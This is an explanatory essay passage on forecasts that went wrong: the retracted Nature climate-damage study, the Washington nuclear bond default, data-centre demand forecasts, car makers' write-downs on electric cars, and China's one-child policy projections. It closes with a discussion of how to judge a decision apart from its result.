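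Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the fault by removing one country at a time and recalculating. Most removals barely changed the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. The dataset wrongly showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that this happened because the figures for 1995–1999 mistakenly used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, and the figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source.

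A separate fault made the estimate look more certain than it was. The study split each country into about 20 regions on average and treated them as largely independent. But Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found that the part of growth the model could not explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. For anything that affects a whole country alike, the number of independent observations that 20 such regions provide is:

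20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

The true loss of information is smaller than this because regional weather varies, but it is still large. In the original study, damage under high and low emissions became statistically distinguishable in 2049. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, that date moved beyond 2100. His range of estimates is wide enough to include both no damage and very severe damage, so his result does not show that warming is harmless.

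Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek figures, added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. Their central estimate for mid-century fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%, while the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method as well as the data, so the small change in the central figure is less reassuring than it seems.

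Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still missed many strong correlations. The authors replied that correlations faded with distance. But in Schötz's figures, regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had an average correlation of 0.66, no lower than for regions closer together. Correlation fades with distance mainly because distant regions are usually in different countries, so a 500-kilometre limit leaves out much of the correlation within China, Russia or the United States.

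*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute took full responsibility and promised to submit a new version. On the same day, NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account. It also announced an independent scientific committee and an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

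In the meantime, EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* offers substitute damage estimates, based on different data, that match the retracted ones "in sign and order of magnitude". This gives the retracted estimates some independent support, but 6% and 19% are also of the same order of magnitude, so the match cannot show which is closer to the truth. EDHEC also describes a criticism from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, that the original method exaggerated losses by adding up delayed effects without letting them fade.

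The direct losses were probably small. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists supervisors' stress tests, including those of the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, all of which used earlier scenarios. Banks and budget offices that used the fifth set lost analysts' time and some credibility. The network's carbon price for reaching net zero by 2050, about $300 a tonne in 2035, did not depend on the study, because modellers had calculated it from an emissions target. A government using that price did not need to revise it, but one that had based a tax on the projected damage would have had to reconsider the tax.

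Much of this could have been found in 2024, since dropping one country at a time is a routine check and a 90% fall in national output should stand out in any table. One of *Nature*'s reviewers wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results", but later approved publication. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, claims that the journal knew of fatal flaws for more than 18 months before the retraction. Even without knowing of any error, the central banks could have kept their old damage function alongside the new one until other researchers had tried to reproduce a result three times larger than earlier ones.

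### Five reactors in Washington State

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year in the two decades before 1973, a rate that doubles demand every ten years. Utilities planned for that growth to continue. In the Pacific Northwest, where dams supplied most of the power and few good sites for new ones remained, planners expected shortages by the 1980s. A consortium of public utilities, the Washington Public Power Supply System, set out to build five nuclear reactors at once.

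Growth in demand then slowed, and US electricity generation rose by about a quarter between 1973 and 1983 instead of doubling. Oil shocks and recessions explain part of the slowdown, but forecasters also gave too little weight to price. If people eventually use 0.5% less electricity for each 1% rise in its price, doubling the price reduces demand by 29%. Expensive new reactors would push prices up, so a utility that built them to meet forecast demand made the forecast less likely to come true.

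The expected cost of the five plants rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion by 1981 because of design changes, delays, poor management and high interest rates. The consortium cancelled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. It had sold $2.25 billion of bonds to pay for them, backed by contracts in which 88 utilities promised to pay whether or not the reactors produced power. In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign those contracts. The consortium defaulted that summer, then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

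Bondholders bore most of the loss on plants 4 and 5 and recovered only part of their money after years of lawsuits. Electricity customers paid for the others. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, had guaranteed most of the cost of the first three plants, and its wholesale prices rose several-fold in the early 1980s. Only plant 2 ever opened, but customers went on paying for plants 1 and 3 as well.

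Seattle made a better decision with the same information. In 1976 its city council considered buying a share of plants 4 and 5, but declined. *Energy 1990*, a study for the city's utility, had concluded that demand would probably grow more slowly than planners assumed and that saving electricity would cost less than generating it. Seattle still paid for the earlier plants through Bonneville, but it avoided the contracts for the last two.

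The utilities that signed that year deserve some sympathy. Growth had almost stopped in 1974, but electricity generation rose by about 6% in 1976, so the slowdown could easily have looked like a passing recession. Their greater mistake was to accept a fixed obligation based on a single growth forecast. Divided equally, the bonds would have come to about $26 million per utility before interest, and some of the utilities served only a few thousand customers.

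### Counting data centres that may never open

Utilities are again planning for rapid growth, this time from data centres for artificial intelligence. Official projections differ widely, as the cost analysis of the US vehicle standards showed. In 1999, during an earlier scare about computers, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would consume half of America's electricity within about a decade, but by 2010 data centres used only around 2%.

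The present growth is far better documented, since companies are building and filling very large sites. Future sites are harder to count. A developer who wants a quick connection may ask three utilities to supply the same 500-megawatt project. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the region appears to need 1,500 megawatts. Developers also tend to request more power than they will use, because asking for more later could delay them by years.

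A planner can weight requests by how far each project has advanced. With invented figures:

| Stage of the request | Requested (gigawatts) | Chance of completion | Expected demand (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract and deposit | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Site secured, no contract | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Enquiry only | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | | 3.8 |

If completed data centres draw 70% of what they requested, the expected demand is about 2.7 gigawatts, little more than a quarter of the total in the queue. But the projects share a risk that this average doesn't reflect. Many of them would fail together if investment in artificial intelligence slowed, which could leave demand far below 2.7 gigawatts, and nearly all might go ahead if investment accelerated.

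Grid operators already make such adjustments. In 2025 the Texas operator, ERCOT, lowered the 2031 peak demand implied by utilities' figures from 218 gigawatts to 145. In Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio had more than 30 gigawatts of data-centre requests when state regulators approved new terms in July 2025. Large new data centres must now pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests soon fell to about 13 gigawatts. Some developers who left may have had real projects that the terms made too expensive, but a drop of more than half suggests that many requests had cost too little to make.

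A data centre's guaranteed payments protect a utility's other customers only while they last. Suppose the utility builds a gas plant for $2.5 billion to serve the data centre and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years. After 12 years, it still has $1.75 billion to recover. If the data centre then closes and no other large buyer appears, households and smaller firms will probably pay the rest. The utility's shareholders may pay some of it if regulators rule that the investment was imprudent, but regulators find this harder after approving the plant.

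In December 2025 Georgia's regulators approved roughly 10 gigawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data centres. Their own staff had warned that household bills could rise by $20 a month or more if the expected customers did not arrive. The company promised that revenue from large customers would lower other bills instead, but that also depends on the demand forecast being right.

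A forecast can also raise customers' bills before anyone builds anything. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to buy generating capacity for a future year, basing the amount on its forecast of peak demand. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, almost half the total cost of the three auctions between July 2024 and December 2025, to existing and expected data centres. A forecast that is too high therefore raises bills at once, but planners cannot remove the risk by choosing a more cautious number, because a forecast that is too low would leave the region short of power, which is also expensive.

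Today's planners have an advantage over those of the 1970s. Households could not sign a contract in 1976 for the electricity they would use in 1990. Much of the new demand now comes from a few very large technology companies, which can pay deposits, guarantee payments or finance their own power stations. A utility that gets such commitments has less need to predict whether the companies' demand will appear.

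### The car makers' write-downs

Car makers also invested ahead of demand, and several reversed course within a few months. A write-down records that an asset is worth less than its value in the company's accounts. Much of the amount written down reflects money the company spent years earlier.

| Company | Announced | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | February 2026 | €22.2 billion |
| Ford | December 2025 | $19.5 billion |
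| Honda | March 2026 | up to ¥2.5 trillion (about $16 billion) |
| General Motors | January 2026 | $6 billion |

General Motors had already taken a charge of $1.6 billion in October 2025. Published totals vary depending on which companies and dates they cover. Alessandro Parodi of Reuters counted about $55 billion in early February, and Semafor's *EV carmakers register $65 billion in write-offs globally* (2026) gave a higher figure less than two weeks later. Both totals came before Honda's announcement in March. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *The Great $60bn EV Reset* had listed Honda at only $1.7 billion.

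Not all of this money was lost on electric cars. Stellantis attributed €5.4 billion of its charge, about a quarter, to other changes in its operations, mostly higher expected warranty costs. It expected to pay about €6.5 billion of the charge (29%) in cash over four years, while $4.2 billion of General Motors' $6 billion charge (70%) was cash for cancelled contracts and settlements with suppliers.

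A missed sales forecast causes a large loss in car making because companies spend so much before they sell any cars. If a company spends €3 billion to develop a model and equip a factory, and sells a million cars, it has to recover €3,000 per car. If it sells 200,000, it has to recover €15,000 per car, which few buyers will pay. Once managers expect the lower sales, the company may lose less by cancelling the model than by finishing it.

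Antonio Filosa, who runs Stellantis, blamed the "cost of over-estimating the pace of the energy transition". In 2022 the company planned for electric cars to make up half of its US sales by 2030. Their share of the whole US market was roughly 6% that year and would have had to grow by about 31% a year to reach half by 2030. At that pace it would have been 10% in 2024, but it was about 8%, so American demand was behind the plan before President Trump returned to office. Ford's electric division was also losing money by then, with losses of $4.7 billion in 2023 and $5.1 billion in 2024.

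Policy changes then widened the gap. After a change of government, the US ended its federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers on 30 September 2025 and weakened its fuel economy and emissions rules. According to the research firm Cox Automotive, US electric car sales reached a record of about 438,000 in the third quarter and fell to about 234,000 in the fourth. That drop overstates the lasting effect, because many people bought early to get the credit. Still, companies had built factories for a market that included both the subsidy and the stricter rules. Congress had extended the credit in 2022 without any Republican votes, so firms had reason to plan for its repeal.

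Competition affected car makers even where demand was strong. Worldwide sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, grew by 20% in 2025 to 20.7 million. The research firm Rho Motion put growth at 17% in China and 33% in Europe, and the decline in North America at 4%. In December, fully electric cars outsold petrol-only cars in the European Union for the first time. But Chinese companies, including BYD, took much of the growth with cheaper models, so a Western company could forecast Chinese demand correctly and still overestimate its own sales. A price war in China also reduced profits.

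The published accounts do not show exactly how much each cause contributed to the losses. A cancelled American pickup truck, for example, may have been too expensive for buyers even with the subsidy, and impossible to sell without it. But the regional figures rule out the simplest explanation, that demand for electric cars fell everywhere.

Shareholders bore most of the cost, and Stellantis's shares fell by more than 20% on the day of its announcement. Suppliers lost orders, and about 1,600 workers at a Kentucky battery plant lost their jobs when Ford decided to convert the plant to make batteries for energy storage. The conversion saves part of the investment. Companies whose production lines could build petrol, hybrid and electric cars together could also change their plans at lower cost. Like insurance, that flexibility adds an expense when the electric forecast is right, because each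 car costs more to build.

The new plans also depend on forecasts. Semafor reports that industry leaders now expect electric cars to make up only about 5% of the US market in the coming years. If policy changes again or batteries become much cheaper, companies that have gone back to large petrol engines may face another round of write-downs.

### A century of Chinese births

In 1979 China had almost a billion people, and its leaders feared that population growth would hold back the economy. Song Jian, a missile scientist, used mathematics from his field to project the population a hundred years ahead. He calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. If they had one each, the population would soon peak and then fall to about 370 million.

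Such results follow from simple arithmetic. Replacing a generation takes about 2.1 children per woman, so three children make each generation about 1.4 times as large as the last. Over a century, or roughly 3.7 generations, that compounds to a factor of about 3.5. China's population was also young, with many future parents already born, which pushes the total higher. The calculation was sound as a projection but poor as a forecast, because Chinese women had already gone from having almost six children each in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979. Much like RCP8.5 later in climate policy, the top path was an unlikely future that made drastic action look reasonable.

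The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that these projections were decisive. Song had powerful computers and the prestige of defence science, while most Chinese social scientists had neither after the Cultural Revolution. His model treated the number of births as something the state could set, much as an engineer adjusts a missile's course. It left out rural families' reasons for wanting children, especially sons, who would work the land and support them in old age. Other scholars give Song less weight, because senior leaders were already calling for a one-child limit in 1979. The projections may have strengthened a decision that those leaders had largely made.

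In September 1980 China's Communist Party published an open letter urging its members to have only one child. Enforcement varied by place and period, and rural couples whose first child was a girl could often have a second. Enforcement was harshest in 1983, when doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations, many of them under pressure or by force. Parents who broke the rules could face heavy fines or lose their jobs. Because many parents wanted a son, sex-selective abortion became common, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105.

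Chinese officials and demographers still disagree about how far the policy itself lowered births. Officials have said that it prevented 400 million births, but they count from the early 1970s, when the government was already promoting later marriage, longer gaps between children and smaller families. Fertility fell from about 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.75 in 1979 and 1.6 in 2000, so nearly three-quarters of the fall came before the one-child policy. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang therefore reject the official claim, and point out that fertility also fell quickly in countries without such limits.

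Daniel Goodkind, another demographer, defended a large figure in 2017. He compared China with other countries and estimated that all its birth restrictions since the early 1970s had made the population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. In 2019 Stuart Gietel-Basten and colleagues built a "synthetic China" from a weighted average of other countries. They found that the campaign of the 1970s had a large effect, but that fertility after 1980 would have followed a statistically similar path without the one-child policy.

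These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Goodkind's total includes the earlier campaign. The main disagreement is about what would have happened after 1980 without the one-child rule. No other country closely resembled China, so any comparison is uncertain. But the evidence seems stronger that the rule added little to the milder policy before it, since fertility was already low for such a poor country and kept falling in many of China's neighbours.

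In 1979 the economist Liang Zhongtang proposed an alternative to the one-child policy: couples should have two children, several years apart. The government let him try this in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, from 1985. The county's population then grew more slowly than the national average. A trial in one county can't establish what would have happened everywhere, but its result was available decades before the policy ended.

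The open letter said that China could adopt a different policy in 30 years, once the pressure of population growth had eased. The pressure eased much sooner, with fertility falling below the replacement level in the early 1990s. Groups of Chinese demographers appealed for change in the 2000s, but the government moved to a general two-child limit only in 2016. By then a large bureaucracy depended on enforcing the old rule and collecting fines. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and the government now encourages people to have more children, with little success so far.

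### Judging a decision apart from its result

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know they should not. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, participants rated the same medical decision as worse if the patient died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases.

A sound decision will sometimes lose money. Suppose a power plant costs 100 and has an 80% chance of meeting enough demand to return 150. Otherwise, it returns 20. The average profit is 24, so building is reasonable, but one in five such plants loses 80. That loss alone doesn't show that building was a mistake. But if losing 80 would bankrupt the utility, it should share the project or build in stages, even if that lowers the average profit.

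A better test of the decision is whether the people who made it had a fair account of the uncertainty. A projection by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, is a useful comparison with the retracted damage study. The office projected that rising temperatures would make the American economy 4% smaller in 2100, with a 5% chance of a loss of at least 21% and a similar chance of a gain of at least 6% (Insurance Journal, 2025). A range that wide makes it hard to defend any policy that depends on one figure.

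One result outside a 90% range is weak evidence against the forecaster, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should miss one time in ten. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. American utilities lowered their ten-year demand forecasts almost every year from 1974 into the early 1980s, and the forecasts still proved too high. The forecasts covered overlapping years, so their errors were not independent, but by 1980 a planner could no longer attribute them to a single recession.

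It also matters who would bear the loss and whether they had any say. Shareholders in a car company accept the risk of a bad investment and can spread their money across many firms. A family that the state prevented from having a second child could do neither, and no later policy change could compensate them. A government should therefore need much stronger evidence to impose such a loss than to run a bank stress test, even if the two forecasts are equally uncertain.

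Finally, a decision is easier to defend if the people who made it could change it and had settled in advance what would make them do so. The central banks could replace a damage function because they revise their scenarios regularly. The 88 utilities learned in time that demand was slowing, but could do little about it because they had promised to pay in all circumstances.

Failures to act are harder to judge because they leave no cancelled factory or write-down. The Texas power grid is a documented exception. In February 2011, cold weather shut down power stations and gas wells, and the grid operator had to cut power to millions of customers in rotation. That summer, federal investigators recommended that generators protect their equipment against freezing, and noted that many had not followed similar advice after a freeze in 1989. Texas did not require the protection, and for ten years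 owners who went without it had lower costs than those who paid for it. In February 2021, a longer and colder storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes, and the state counted 246 deaths. The legislature required winter protection a few months later.
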